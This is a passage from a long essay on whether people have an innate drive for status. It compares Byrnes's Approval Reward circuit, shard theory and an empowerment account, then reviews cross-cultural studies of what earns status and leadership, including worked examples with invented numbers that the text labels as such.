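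To test the claim, researchers would need a definition of status that does not mention what people pursue. For prestige, they might count how often others choose to listen to someone, copy her or defer to her when they could ignore her without penalty. They could then go to a community they had not studied, record which activities earn this treatment, and predict which ones the children will take up over the next ten years. A town where admiration was shifting from one activity to another would make a better test, because people's ambitions should shift too. The claim would be weakened if people kept putting effort into things that no longer earned anyone's regard, or if researchers could predict just as well by assuming that children do what their parents did.

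New technology might provide another test. Byrnes, who thinks that no gene could specify status itself, mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital companions. Someone with such a companion may feel admired all day without anyone thinking well of her. If most people were content with that and stopped caring what other humans thought of them, status would look like sugar, which a drive happened to track until a substitute such as sucralose came along. Byrnes also wonders whether the question has a definite answer, since people use "status" so loosely.

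### Whether status is a single motive

According to another commenter, Tyre conflates four things. People may want something because of what they understand about the world, not just because of how it feels at the time. They may plan for it over months or years. All their efforts in some area of life may serve a single purpose. And that purpose may exactly match something that can be defined without looking at what people want, such as inclusive genetic fitness, which is defined from the theory of evolution.

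Tyre's examples are good evidence of understanding and planning, but the commenter thinks these are common anyway. People plan for years to have children, and take care over their appearance because they expect it to attract a partner. The argument that evolution left people with many separate desires concerns the other two features, unity and an exact match, and the commenter doubts that status has either. The commenter thinks most people have a collection of motives related to status, though a few, perhaps sociopaths, may pursue it as a single goal.

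Some of these motives are easy to tell apart. Prestige and the status that comes from frightening people, for example, already have different names. Many people also devote themselves to a musician or a video game, and other commenters on the post doubted that this was really status-seeking. A defender of Tyre replied that the drive is for status as humans experience it, whether or not outsiders value it. This may save the claim about video games, where players can impress one another, but it also widens the target, so more pursuits count as hitting it.

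Researchers could test whether status-seeking comes from one motive or several by changing one source of regard and watching how much a person cares about the others. If there is a single drive, a musician who suddenly becomes famous should care less, or at least differently, about being the best player in her chess club and about being the parent whom other parents defer to. If there are several drives, fame might satisfy her wish to be admired without changing her wish to win. Showing that people who want one kind of status also tend to want the others would not be enough, because an energetic or anxious person might want more of everything. If the motives are separate, we might still be able to predict the targets of each, but status would no longer be a good counterexample to Yudkowsky's thousand shards.

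## The view that a drive is a fixed rule whose content comes from a person's surroundings

If status-seeking turns out to be several motives, we still need to explain where they come from and why they so often go together. Byrnes thinks they all come from one innate rule, roughly that it feels good when someone who matters to me feels good about me. On this account, the cricketer and the pious woman inherited the same rule, but their neighbours admired different things, which gave the rule different content. Byrnes can therefore agree with Tyre that people everywhere seek one another's regard, while denying that they evolved a drive for status itself.

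### Why genes cannot specify status

The grounding problem makes it hard for an inherited circuit to respond to the thought "she thinks well of me", and harder still for one to reward status. The circuit would have to find the thought "my standing has risen" among millions of unlabelled patterns, in a brain that might represent standing in terms of cricket averages or knowledge of scripture. Byrnes accepts that evolution has somehow got people to want status, since many plainly do, but he denies that it could have produced a drive that targets only status. Any cue that genes can pick out will also occur in situations that have little to do with status, so the drive will make people want other things as well.

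If Byrnes is right, there should be motives that look like status-seeking but sometimes conflict with it. He mentions people who stand up for a principle although they expect everyone to scorn them for it. But someone who thinks people inherit a rough concept of rank could reject the argument's first step.

### From other people's feelings to one's own reward

The circuit Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* starts with compassion and ends with the wish to be admired. For example, a man might look up from his desk as his boss, Zoe, turns towards him.

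Crude detectors in his brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or gait and switch on a signal that means, in effect, "I am thinking about a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts off his attention to his bodily sensations. Normally his concepts of feelings, such as tension or pleasure, have to match those sensations. During the interruption, they instead settle on whatever fits the rest of his thoughts, which are now about Zoe. If Zoe looks pleased, his concept of pleasure becomes active.

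From his own moments of pleasure, one of the learned predictors has already learned to turn that concept into a signal the steering part of the brain can use. It learns only while he is attending to his own body, so Zoe's moods don't interfere with its training. When it signals pleasure while the "thinking about a person" signal is on, the steering part treats the combination as a sign that the other person is pleased. This would solve the grounding problem for feelings, but not for anything else Zoe has in mind. If he imagines that she is looking at a saxophone, the steering part can't use that information, because it has no innate signal for a saxophone. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel.

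The man's reaction also depends on where the other person falls on a scale from friend to enemy, and on his own arousal, the alertness that comes with a high-stakes encounter. He finds a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant. With an enemy, both reactions are reversed, which produces spite. Arousal makes the reaction stronger, so the man may feel equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss, but his boss's moods will affect him more.

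So far the circuit would only make the man want his friends to be happy. Byrnes adds no new parts to explain why the man also wants them to admire him. He points out that the circuit fires hardest when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face the man, or walks up and says "hey", and that the other person is almost always thinking about the man at those moments. The pleasure the man detects most strongly in others therefore tends to go with thoughts of him, and he learns to value "Zoe feels good about me" more than "Zoe feels good". Byrnes calls this reward Approval Reward. It has an unpleasant counterpart when friends and idols seem to feel bad about him.

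The last step relies on a coincidence in timing, so the rule tracks admiration only roughly. Zoe might catch his eye while she is smiling about her holiday, and on Byrnes's account he should still get a little reward. That seems plausible, since a cheerful greeting is pleasant even from someone who is cheerful about something else.

### Imagined audiences and pride

Because learned predictors respond to thoughts, a person can feel approval while alone. *Social drives 2* describes how somebody can get a reward just by picturing how a friend would react. This reward is much weaker than that of a real compliment, but it is available at any moment. Byrnes says he would not be surprised if a typical person turned to it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. The number is a guess, and his evidence is mainly introspective. For example, when someone important to him praises one of his posts,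 he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining that reader enjoying each paragraph.

Byrnes thinks this is what pride is. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride as he puts his on, because at the back of his mind he imagines his friends seeing him. It would also explain why people often keep to a norm when nobody could find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed, opaque box with a giant spider inside. The anxiety doesn't stop as soon as you know the spider can't get out, just as the shame of lying doesn't stop as soon as you know the lie won't be found out.

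Imagined approval also shapes which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes describes a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as an addiction to a dumb book. If his friends were bookish, he would lament the restlessness that keeps dragging him outside. Byrnes argues that thinking about themselves tends to make people picture how they look to others, so the desires that others admire feel good to reflect on. People then use willpower to support those desires. The pious woman could sincerely deny that she prays to be admired, even if admiration is why piety feels like her true self and idleness feels like a lapse.

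Some evolutionary psychologists, including Robert Trivers, explain such denials by an evolved instinct for self-deception. Byrnes rejects this for the same reason he rejects the idea of an innate desire for status. He argues that genes cannot target a learned concept, whether to make someone want it or to make her wrong about it.

### Credit, prestige and norms

A person with Approval Reward wants credit for whatever pleases other people and tries to avoid blame. This can lead to kindness, but also to flattery and to officials pretending not to have noticed a problem. She also wants people to be glad to see her in general, which is the wish for prestige. And she wants to behave in ways her friends and idols would think well of, which usually means following their norms.

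Many writers on status would put prestige first and treat credit and good behaviour as ways of getting it. Byrnes compares the two explanations by asking what goes through his mind when he brings Zoe good news. If prestige were the goal, he would be pleased because Zoe will now like him more. He thinks he is pleased because the news will make her happy, and that any gain in her opinion of him is incidental. He regards the dispute as minor because both explanations predict more or less the same behaviour, but it matters for identifying the drive's general target. Tyre's "status" and Byrnes's "good feelings about me" could be told apart if a person could please someone without rising in her esteem, for example by watching her open a gift he had given anonymously.

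Byrnes expects people to pick up norms from those whose opinions matter to them and to ignore the rest. Thirteen-year-olds admire and copy seventeen-year-olds, and may make a show of breaking the norms of forty-year-olds. Even people who pride themselves on rebelling are usually following someone's norms, perhaps a film character's. The first person to wear a new fashion follows no existing norm, but she still hopes her friends will like it.

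Many researchers instead think that people have psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a set of mechanisms that lead people to detect their community's rules, comply with them and punish those who break them. Punishment is the hardest of these for Byrnes to explain. A commenter on his post noted that punishing a dishonest person wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Approval could not start the practice in a community where nobody had ever punished anyone.

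Byrnes answered with an explanation in two stages. In the first, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. In the second, everybody sees scenes like this and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Getting angry at a liar then shows that one cares about honesty, and it can win approval from others who care about it. The commenter found this plausible. However, the explanation depends on whatever makes Alice's brain switch from treating Beth as a friend to treating her as an enemy, and Byrnes says he has not worked that out in detail.

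### Person-first and desire-first

Byrnes uses the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur, to distinguish two ways in which a fixed rule could produce a particular target. In the route he calls person-first, Bob starts out with best friends or favourite celebrities who love wine. When he talks knowledgeably about wine, they feel good, and noticing this rewards him. Later he only has to imagine their reaction, and eventually he is proud of being a connoisseur. If his friends had loved chess, he would have learned chess openings instead.

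In the desire-first route, Bob loves the taste of wine. When he sees an acquaintance or a film character enthusing about wine, the wine excites him, and some of that excitement turns into admiration for the enthusiast. He now admires people who admire connoisseurs, so Approval Reward makes him want to be a connoisseur himself.

Byrnes suggests that desire-first may also work without any such people. He knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat the boss in a video game and is overjoyed when they do, even if they tell him they don't care. The boy finds the game thrilling, and in his mind the thrill carries over to whoever is watching. Byrnes first explained this as a false belief that other people share one's tastes. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which might persist even when the person knows that others don't share the taste, but he is unsure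 of the details. He cares about them partly because he wants to know which route would better suit a brain-like AI.

In the person-first route, a person's surroundings supply the target, while in the desire-first route they supply the possible idols. Which of those idols Bob admires depends on his palate. A boy with Bob's palate who grew up in a town where nobody drank would have no connoisseurs to admire, and might never taste wine.

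### Two villages

A small calculation shows how one rule can give children different targets. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of real children. A child tries two activities, sport and prayer, and for each she has a value V, which starts at zero and measures how much she wants to do it. After each try she gets a reward r, which is 1 if people approve and 0 if they don't, and the value moves a tenth of the way towards the reward:

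V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

If an activity's value V is 0.5, approval raises it to 0.55 and lack of approval lowers it to 0.45. When V starts at 0 and people approve a fraction p of the time, its average after n tries is p(1 − 0.9ⁿ), because each try closes a tenth of the gap between the average and p. Village A approves of sport 80% of the time and prayer 20% of the time. Village B does the reverse.

| Village and activity | Approval | Average value after 20 tries | Average value in the limit |
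|---|---|---|---|
| A, sport | 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A, prayer | 20% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B, sport | 20% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| B, prayer | 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The children have identical drives, but after 20 tries at each activity, the average child in village A wants sport four times as much as prayer, and in village B the ratio is reversed.

Suppose one child in village B innately enjoys sport, so each try brings her an extra reward e whether or not anyone approves. After many tries, her value for sport approaches 0.2 + e and her value for prayer approaches 0.8. She will prefer sport only if e is greater than 0.6, meaning she enjoys each game more than 60% as much as full approval. This threshold equals the gap between the two approval rates. If village B approved of prayer 60% of the time and sport 40% of the time, e would only need to exceed 0.2. Innate tastes should therefore show more clearly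 where a community has no strong preference. The calculation leaves out the desire-first route. If the girl came to admire the few athletes in village B, their approval would count for more with her, and she could prefer sport even if she enjoyed it less.

Children who start out the same, in the same surroundings, can come to value different activities by chance. Suppose the village approves of prayer half the time and of sport half the time, and each child chooses whichever has the higher value so far, or picks at random when they are equal. A child whose first approval follows a prayer now values prayer at 0.1 and sport at zero. Prayers that go without approval can shrink that value but never bring it to zero, so she always chooses prayer from then on. The first approval comes on the second try on average, and about half the children settle on prayer and the rest on sport.

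The same habit would produce dissenters in village A, where one child in five would happen to get her first approval for prayer and would keep praying among people who mostly admire athletes. This result depends on children never retrying what they have dropped. If they sometimes went back to the other activity, the dissenters in village A would discover that sport earned more approval, and in the evenly balanced village neither activity would keep its lead for long. Real children do retry activities, for example when school timetables or parents make them, so the calculation probably exaggerates how permanent early luck is.

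### Brothers, sisters and kibbutz peers

Approval Reward is a proposal, but researchers have a fair idea of the rule in one human case, the aversion most people feel to sex with their siblings. Genes cannot specify who a person's siblings are, so the rule has to rely on a cue that usually goes with being a sibling. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck suggested in 1891 that the cue was living together in early childhood.

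Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, provided an accidental test of Westermarck's account. Children there used to grow up in small peer groups that ate, bathed and slept together in a children's house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that among nearly 2,800 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim, only a handful were between members of the same peer group, and none were between people who had spent all of their first six years together. No rule forbade such marriages. On Westermarck's account, they were rare because children develop a sexual aversion to whoever they grow up with.

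The marriage records are weaker evidence than they look, because peer groups were so small that few people would have married within them anyway. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed people who had grown up in these groups, many remembered feeling attracted or indifferent to their peers, and few described anything like disgust.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) reported a more direct test in *The architecture of human kin detection*. According to Scientific American's *Evolving a Mechanism to Avoid Sex with Siblings*, they relied on natural variation among families because researchers can't move children between homes for an experiment. More than 600 people answered questions about their family histories. Each then answered one of three sets of questions, about how altruistically they behaved towards their siblings, how disgusted they felt at the idea of sex with them, or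 how wrong they thought incest was between other people.

Lieberman and colleagues found that two cues predicted the answers. One was having seen one's mother care for the other child as a newborn, which only an older sibling can have done. The other was the number of years the two had lived together. They argue that the brain combines these cues into an unconscious estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, which the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* calls a kinship index. This index governs generosity towards the person, aversion to sex with them and support for a general norm against incest. Tooby inferred that siblings who spend long periods apart may not develop the aversion, since they miss the cues.

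The data are correlations between self-reports, and families in which siblings live together longer may differ in other ways. Still, the case has the structure that Byrnes proposes for admiration. The general target is "whoever is probably my sibling", and the particular target is a boy called Daniel. Someone who knows the rule and the household's history can predict both, including mistakes about who is a sibling.

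Tooby and Cosmides think evolution gives drives narrow targets, and in UCSB's announcement of the study Tooby presented it as a sign that evolution finely regulates social behaviour. A drive can evidently have a narrow target and still be a fixed rule with open content. The sibling rule picks out only siblings, but leaves completely open which individuals those are. Its targets are also easier to detect than those of Approval Reward, because a child can see and hear a brother every day but cannot see or hear an opinion. Even this rule needs a learned input, because a girl has to know which woman is her mother before she can notice that her mother is nursing a newborn.

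### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment, accept that drives and surroundings together produce targets but doubt that the drive has to be as elaborate as Byrnes's circuit. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they share Byrnes's assumption that simple innate rewards train a brain that starts out with hardly any concepts. Earlier that year, Turner had argued that genes have no direct access to learned concepts.

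Pope and Turner's main example is a baby learning to want juice. The baby happens to drink some, the sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of reaching for a pouch in plain view. After many repetitions the child has what they call a shard, a learned piece of decision-making that becomes active when juice seems within reach and favours plans that lead to it. As the child's world model grows, these plans come to include asking for juice or walking to the shop. An adult's values are the whole collection of shards, each active in its own circumstances. These shards differ from Yudkowsky's shards of desire, which are the separate drives that evolution left behind.

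Shard theory puts more weight than Byrnes does on a person's history and on the situations in which a value operates. The emigrant cricketer's love of the game might become active on a mown field or among teammates. In a country without either, it would seldom come up, so it would have little chance to fade and could return in full on her first visit home. This prediction differs from the steady decline that continued disappointment would cause. Pope and Turner say much less about which social rewards are innate, so their theory alone does not explain why admiration should matter as reliably as juice does. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has also objected that the theory fits poorly with evidence that values are heritable.

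### Status as a kind of control

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks people need no innate social reward to want status. In an exchange with Byrnes, he argued that the brain's main learning signal is something close to empowerment, which measures how strongly a creature's actions influence the future state of its world. Technically, empowerment is the mutual information between the actions and that future state, meaning how much one could learn about the state by knowing which action the creature chose. A baby that maximises empowerment will learn to control its limbs, because at first they move almost at random.

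Cannell then argues that parents' minds are also part of the baby's world. What parents believe and want determines whether the baby gets fed, picked up or told off, so the same signal drives the child to learn how to influence them, and later to influence friends and strangers. Cannell treats status as roughly a measure of how much influence a person has over other people's beliefs and actions, so a drive for control will lead people to seek it. On this view the drive's general target is even broader than in Byrnes's account, and a person's surroundings determine that they seek influence through cricket.

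Byrnes objects that a creature cannot calculate what will empower it without knowing its future. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms but newborn humans do not, even though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell answers that neither has to work anything out in advance, because the difference comes mostly from the shape of their arms. Human babies flail the short limbs they have, and any inherited bias could be slight.

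They also disagree about what differences between people show. Byrnes's rule of thumb is that when people in one culture vary in how much they want something, an innate drive is probably involved, because nearly everyone would learn to want it if that were simply a good strategy. He thinks variation between cultures usually points to learning. He infers an innate drive for status because people in every culture seem to want it, and within each culture some want it far more than others. Cannell replies that genes could influence general settings, such as the balance between curiosity and control, and that people with different settings would end up caring about status to different degrees.

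Cannell's proposal is simpler, and it accounts well for ambition that aims at power. It has more trouble explaining why people want admiration that brings no influence. People enjoy imagining the approval of a dead grandmother or a cartoon hero, though they cannot affect what either thinks. Cannell could say that a habit learned with living people carries over, but then the habit ought to weaken as the person learns that it gives her no influence. If people want admiration for the control it brings, it is also odd that a shy person may treasure one kind remark from an idol she will never meet again. Cannell thinks that empathy and altruism depend partly on innate circuitry of their own, so he does not extend the explanation to everything social.

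### The sense of should

Some conformity does not seem to aim at admiration or control. People wait until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet, and they pass the salt when asked. *The sense of should* (Theriault, Young and Barrett, 2021) explains this by the brain's energy use, which in humans is about a fifth of the body's total. The brain saves energy by predicting what will happen, and it uses more when its predictions fail. If a woman does something her companions do not expect, their reactions become harder for her to predict. Meeting their expectations keeps her social world predictable, which saves energy. She experiences this pressure to conform as mild anxiety at the thought of doing otherwise.

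Theriault and colleagues separate the sense of should from the wish for a good reputation, which they also think is real. They point out that non-conformists are often popular, so conforming cannot just be a way of winning acceptance. They also cite Adam Smith's observation that someone who cared only about approval would need only to appear fit for society. Barrett, one of the three researchers, has a theory of learned emotions that leaves little room for inherited emotion circuits. The paper proposes no dedicated module for the sense of should, which could arise from general abilities to learn and predict in anyone who lives among other people.

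The account of Theriault and colleagues explains the arbitrary content of norms at least as simply as Byrnes's Approval Reward does, because any expectation will do if others hold it. Byrnes could explain many of the same cases through imagined disapproval, so a useful test would be a case in which people would approve of something they did not expect. Suppose a woman thinks of throwing a surprise party that she is sure her friends will love. Byrnes's account gives her a reason to look forward to it. On the account of Theriault and colleagues, breaking her friends' expectations should also make her somewhat uneasy, however well she thinks the party will go. She could have both feelings, and measuring them across many such cases would show how much each contributes.

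A second difference is whose expectations matter. Byrnes says people conform to those they regard as friends or as important. If predictability is what matters, people should conform most to those they deal with most, such as a dull colleague at the next desk. The thirteen-year-old who flouts her parents' norms is a problem for this version, since her parents affect the predictability of her day more than almost anyone else does.

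### How much of the circuit is conjecture

Byrnes worked out his circuit mainly by reasoning from everyday experience and from what neuroscientists know about simpler drives. Nobody has found the neurons that would register friend or enemy. Byrnes guesses that they are two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, by analogy with hunger, where one group of cells is active when an animal is hungry and a neighbouring group when it is full. He also does not know where the "thinking about a person" signal is.

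The animal evidence Byrnes cites is suggestive at most. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it, which fits the idea that a friend's distress is unpleasant. But Byrnes concedes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that a simpler mechanism could explain such results. For example, rats may squeak in a certain way when happy, and other rats may find that squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike, as the spiteful half of his circuit would suggest.

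Byrnes also uses the theory to explain sociopathy and some features of autism. He suggests that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, so other people's feelings barely register with them, while drives such as hunger work normally because they do not depend on arousal in the same way. He proposed these explanations after the facts were known, and he labels much of this as speculation.

He suggests that researchers could look for the circuit by starting from one of the brainstem's detectors for other people, such as the one for faces, tracing which cells it connects to, and studying those cells one by one. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks could be years rather than decades away, would speed this up. He finds it very elegant that one circuit could explain so much social behaviour, but says there was no particular reason to expect this, since there could equally well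 have been two, three or seven. If there were several, each might still be a fixed rule whose content comes from a person's surroundings. But it would no longer be clear why a person who craves credit should also crave admiration, and researchers would have to work out each circuit's targets separately.

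## What earns status in different societies

We can study what earns admiration in different places without knowing which brain circuit produces the wish for it. The invented examples of the cricketer and the pious woman suggest that the answer is different everywhere, but they may exaggerate. People everywhere might seek admiration for the same particular things, so that a girl could move from one town to another and keep all her ambitions, or they might share only the general wish to be admired.

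### Ratings from fourteen nations

In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked 2,751 people in 14 countries how 240 acts, traits and events would affect a person's status and reputation among their peers. The countries included Brazil, China, Eritrea, Estonia, Japan and Zimbabwe. Participants rated each item once for a man and once for a woman, on a scale from −4 (a great loss of status) to +4 (a great gain). They were college students, except for a group of Roma adults in Romania and a community sample in Brazil, and their average age was about 23.

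Most of the items came from American undergraduates. One group suggested things that would raise somebody's status, and another suggested things that would lower it. After removing duplicates and vague entries, the researchers had 175 items. Colleagues who knew other cultures added more over the years. For example, a Chinese colleague thought that having a son might raise status in China more than having a daughter, so the researchers added an item for each.

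Averaged across the countries, being a trusted group member raised status most, with a score of 3.05, followed by being intelligent, getting into a prestigious university, leading exceptionally well and having wide knowledge. Honesty, kindness and hard work were also among the top 15. Being known as a thief lowered status most, with a score of −3.30, followed by being unclean or dirty and being stupid. Health, support from relatives and general usefulness to the group mattered about equally for men's and women's status, and Buss and colleagues consider these candidates for universal sources of status.

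Some items affected men's and women's status very differently. Acting masculine raised men's status and lowered women's, and acting feminine did the reverse. These two items showed the largest sex differences on the list. Being a virgin helped a woman's standing and harmed a man's. So even in one town, a brother and sister with the same wish for approval might gain it by pursuing different things. Most of the other sex differences were small or moderate. Buss and colleagues had expected wealth and career success to matter more for men, but among the ways of getting resources, only hunting mattered more for them.

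The clearest national differences appear in *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*, UT Austin's announcement of the study. Practising witchcraft damaged a person's status in Zimbabwe and Eritrea but made almost no difference in Estonia, Russia or the United States. A good sense of humour raised status everywhere, though the gain was large in Poland, moderate in China, South Korea and Japan, and slight in Eritrea.

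Humour affects status in the same direction everywhere and differs only in how much it counts. The effect of witchcraft may differ because people believe different things about what witches can do. Someone who thinks a witch can make a neighbour's child ill has good reason to think badly of witches, whereas someone who thinks magic is impossible may see witchcraft as just an odd hobby. If so, Zimbabweans and Estonians could have the same aversion to people who harm others and differ only in their beliefs about the world.

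Buss and colleagues recognise that their results depend on how broadly they describe a source of status. Canadians might esteem skill at hockey, Europeans skill at football, and some Amazonian peoples success in chest-pounding duels, yet all three could count as athletic prowess. The researchers offer no method for choosing the right level of description and suspect the problem may be only partly solvable.

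### How much agreement a correlation shows

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Pride and shame*, used the same ratings to measure how far the nations agreed. They calculated each country's average rating for every item, then correlated these averages for each pair of countries. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 for men's status and from 0.82 to 0.98 for women's, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The average was about 0.9 for both, and the researchers concluded that people have a "universal grammar of status criteria".

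However, two countries can have a high correlation while agreeing on little more than which items are good and which are bad. Suppose that half the items raise status and half lower it, and that in both countries the good ones average +2 and the bad ones −2. Individual items vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, but the variation in one country is unrelated to the variation in the other. The two countries then disagree completely about which good things are best. The shared difference between good and bad contributes 2² = 4 to the variance of the ratings, and the unshared variation contributes 1² = 1, so the correlation is

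4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80

If the standard deviation were 0.7, the correlation would be 0.89. These numbers are invented, and the real countries probably agree more than the imaginary ones. But the real list splits almost evenly, with 123 items that raised status and 117 that lowered it, so much of the reported agreement could come from the difference between items that raise status, such as being kind, and items that lower it, such as being a thief.

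Researchers could check this by correlating countries' ratings on the 123 status-raising items alone. These correlations would be lower simply because those items differ less from one another, so researchers would need to compare them with the agreement between two random halves of a single country's raters. If Brazilian raters agreed with Japanese raters almost as well as one half of the Brazilian raters agreed with the other, the case for shared targets would be much stronger.

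Durkee and colleagues also had 211 American online workers imagine having each of the 240 items as their reputation and say how much pride or shame they would feel. Expected pride had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the status ratings from each of the 14 countries, and expected shame had correlations of −0.74 to −0.88. Pride depended more on how much an item raised status, and shame more on how much it lowered status. This is what we would expect if pride and shame help people manage their standing, and it would also fit Byrnes's idea that pride is imagined approval.

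The result is weaker evidence about other countries than it seems. Since American and Zimbabwean status ratings correlate at more than 0.9, anything that tracks the American ratings will track the Zimbabwean ones too. Items on which the countries disagree would be more informative. Durkee and colleagues think pride and shame respond to local status in the same way everywhere, even where different things earn it. If so, a Zimbabwean with a reputation for witchcraft should feel ashamed of it, while an Estonian with the same reputation should hardly care.

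### Benefits to other people

Theories of status disagree about why such different things earn it. In one theory, people rise by being valuable to their group. In another, they rise by making others afraid to oppose them. A third combines the two, with each route working independently. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) tested these theories in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*. They asked new groups of Americans whether a person described by each of the 240 items would be likely to benefit those around them, would sacrifice their own welfare for others, could harm or punish their peers, and would use intimidation to get what they wanted. About 100 people answered each of these four questions, and the researchers used the average answers to predict the status ratings from the 14 countries.

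All four answers predicted higher status when considered separately. When they were analysed together, the two about benefits remained strong predictors. An item rated one standard deviation higher on either of these had a status score 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations higher, with the other answers held constant. The ability to harm others had a standardised effect of only 0.11 on men's status, and its effect on women's was not clearly different from zero. Willingness to harm others had no reliable effect on either. Together the four answers accounted for 90% of the variation in status. Durkee and colleagues conclude that the power to hurt people earns lasting status mainly when it also helps the group, as when a leader stops bullies.

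If this is right, the general target of status-seeking is being useful to the people around you, whatever the particular achievement. A good cricketer helps her team win and entertains the town. A pious woman may be useful to neighbours who think her prayers protect them, or who trust devout people to keep their word.

The main weakness is that the first question comes close to measuring status itself, which it is supposed to explain. The question was whether a person would be an "asset" or a "liability" to others, and anyone who thinks well of honest people will call an honest person an asset. General approval could therefore produce both the benefit ratings and the status ratings. The benefit ratings also all came from Americans, so they cannot show whether cultures differ in what they find useful. Durkee and colleagues point out that conformity may seem useful in some cultures and nonconformity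 in others. Still, the accuracy of the predictions suggests that such differences are modest for the items on this list.

Fear may still matter in other settings. Durkee and colleagues describe earlier studies in which groups of people who had just met gave influence to intimidating members as well as admired ones, though the intimidating members' advantage faded with time. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng et al. list the benefit study among several that question the importance of dominance, or rank held through intimidation.

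Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2023), in *Status-impact assessment*, suggest that people inherit rough expectations about status, such as that useful skills earn it and selfishness loses it, and then adjust these to their surroundings. Nobody could have inherited an admiration for computer programming, but a person could admire it as a useful skill. The researchers also found, among about 800 people in each of India and the United States, that those who cared more about status rated what earns it more as their peers did. Wanting status may make people pay attention to what earns it, or people who understand the rules may do better and come to want more. Either way, people seem to learn much of what they know about status by watching those around them.

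### Leaders in 59 societies

All 14 samples came from countries with universities, and students in Poland and Colombia have a lot in common. Ethnographies, which anthropologists write after living with a community, cover a much wider range of societies. Garfield, Syme and Hagen (2020), in *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, studied 1,212 passages about leaders in 59 mostly nonindustrial societies. The passages came from an archive that includes a sample of well-described cultures, one picked at random from each of 60 world regions. Two of the researchers read every passage and noted whether it gave evidence for each of 109 features, covering what leaders did, what they were like, and what they and their followers gained or lost.

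Nine features of leaders were common and varied little with region, way of making a living, type of group or the leader's sex. Passages from 81% of the societies described leaders as knowledgeable or intelligent, from 78% as settling conflicts, and from 61% as generous. These findings fit the idea that people rise by being useful. The nine also included wealth, at 66%, and strategically favouring relatives, at 64%, which students might be less likely to call admirable.

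The rest of the record varied much more. Evidence for 83 of the 109 features turned up in fewer than half of the societies. Passages about war leaders tended to mention bravery and aggression, and those about the leaders of family groups mentioned age and good advice. Leaders among hunter-gatherers were especially likely to have no power to compel others. The Pawnee of North America thought a jealous or aggressive temperament unsuitable in a chief, but a chief in the Trobriand Islands could have an offender killed by sorcery, or at least frightened almost to death by the belief that sorcerers were after him.

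Shamans and other leaders with supernatural powers complicate the link between status and benefits. They appeared in 95 of the passages, where writers tended to describe them as both experienced and feared. Their knowledge let them cure people and also harm them. A reputation for supernatural power has made these people leaders, though a reputation for witchcraft lowers a Zimbabwean student's status. Healers and witches play different roles, but "supernatural power" can describe both, so it can be a source of either honour or disgrace.

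This evidence has two limits. An ethnographer may not have recorded a leader's generosity, for example, so a low percentage doesn't show that a feature was absent. Leadership and admiration also don't always go together. Some communities appoint a "chief for a day" to run a work party, but that person has little standing once the work is done. Garfield and Hagen found elders in one community of former hunter-gatherers who were greatly respected but had little influence. High status was the most commonly mentioned quality of leaders, with evidence from more than 90% of societies, but two thirds of the passages did not mention it. The study is therefore better evidence about what people want from leaders than about whom they admire.

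### Hunters, worshippers and modest men

Fieldworkers have found that people gain prestige in different ways in different societies. Buss and colleagues note that skilled hunters gain status among the Aché of Paraguay, and that old people among the Tiwi of northern Australia could command valuable political resources or information. Leaders who cannot force anyone to follow them rely on persuasion, and Garfield and colleagues note that such leaders are often skilled public speakers.

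The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon farm, hunt, fish and gather. No Tsimane man has coercive authority over another, and there is little wealth to compete for, according to *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers*. Status still brings social benefits that help people through bad times. When the anthropologist Chris von Rueden and colleagues had Tsimane villagers rank men from photographs, a man's size mattered most for judging who would win a fight, while having allies mattered more for influence and respect.

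Piety can also earn a good reputation. The anthropologist Eleanor Power lived in two villages in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, and recorded who took part in worship and who performed demanding acts of devotion, such as walking over hot coals. Neighbours considered those who did so more devout and credited them with qualities that benefit others. These people also had more relationships of mutual support. Some psychologists would class such virtue as a third route to status, alongside competence and fear. *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status* describes this kind of virtue as going beyond conformity to norms.

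Power's evidence is correlational, so worshippers may be well regarded because generous people are drawn to worship. If devotion does earn regard, there are two possible reasons. Neighbours might take a demanding act of worship as a sign that someone is committed and dependable. In that case, another demanding act would work as well in a village that valued it, and piety would be one form of trustworthiness. Or neighbours might admire devotion for its own sake, because they want to be devout themselves. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by studying neighbours who do not share the faith, who should trust worshippers more if devotion signals dependability but not if only believers admire it.

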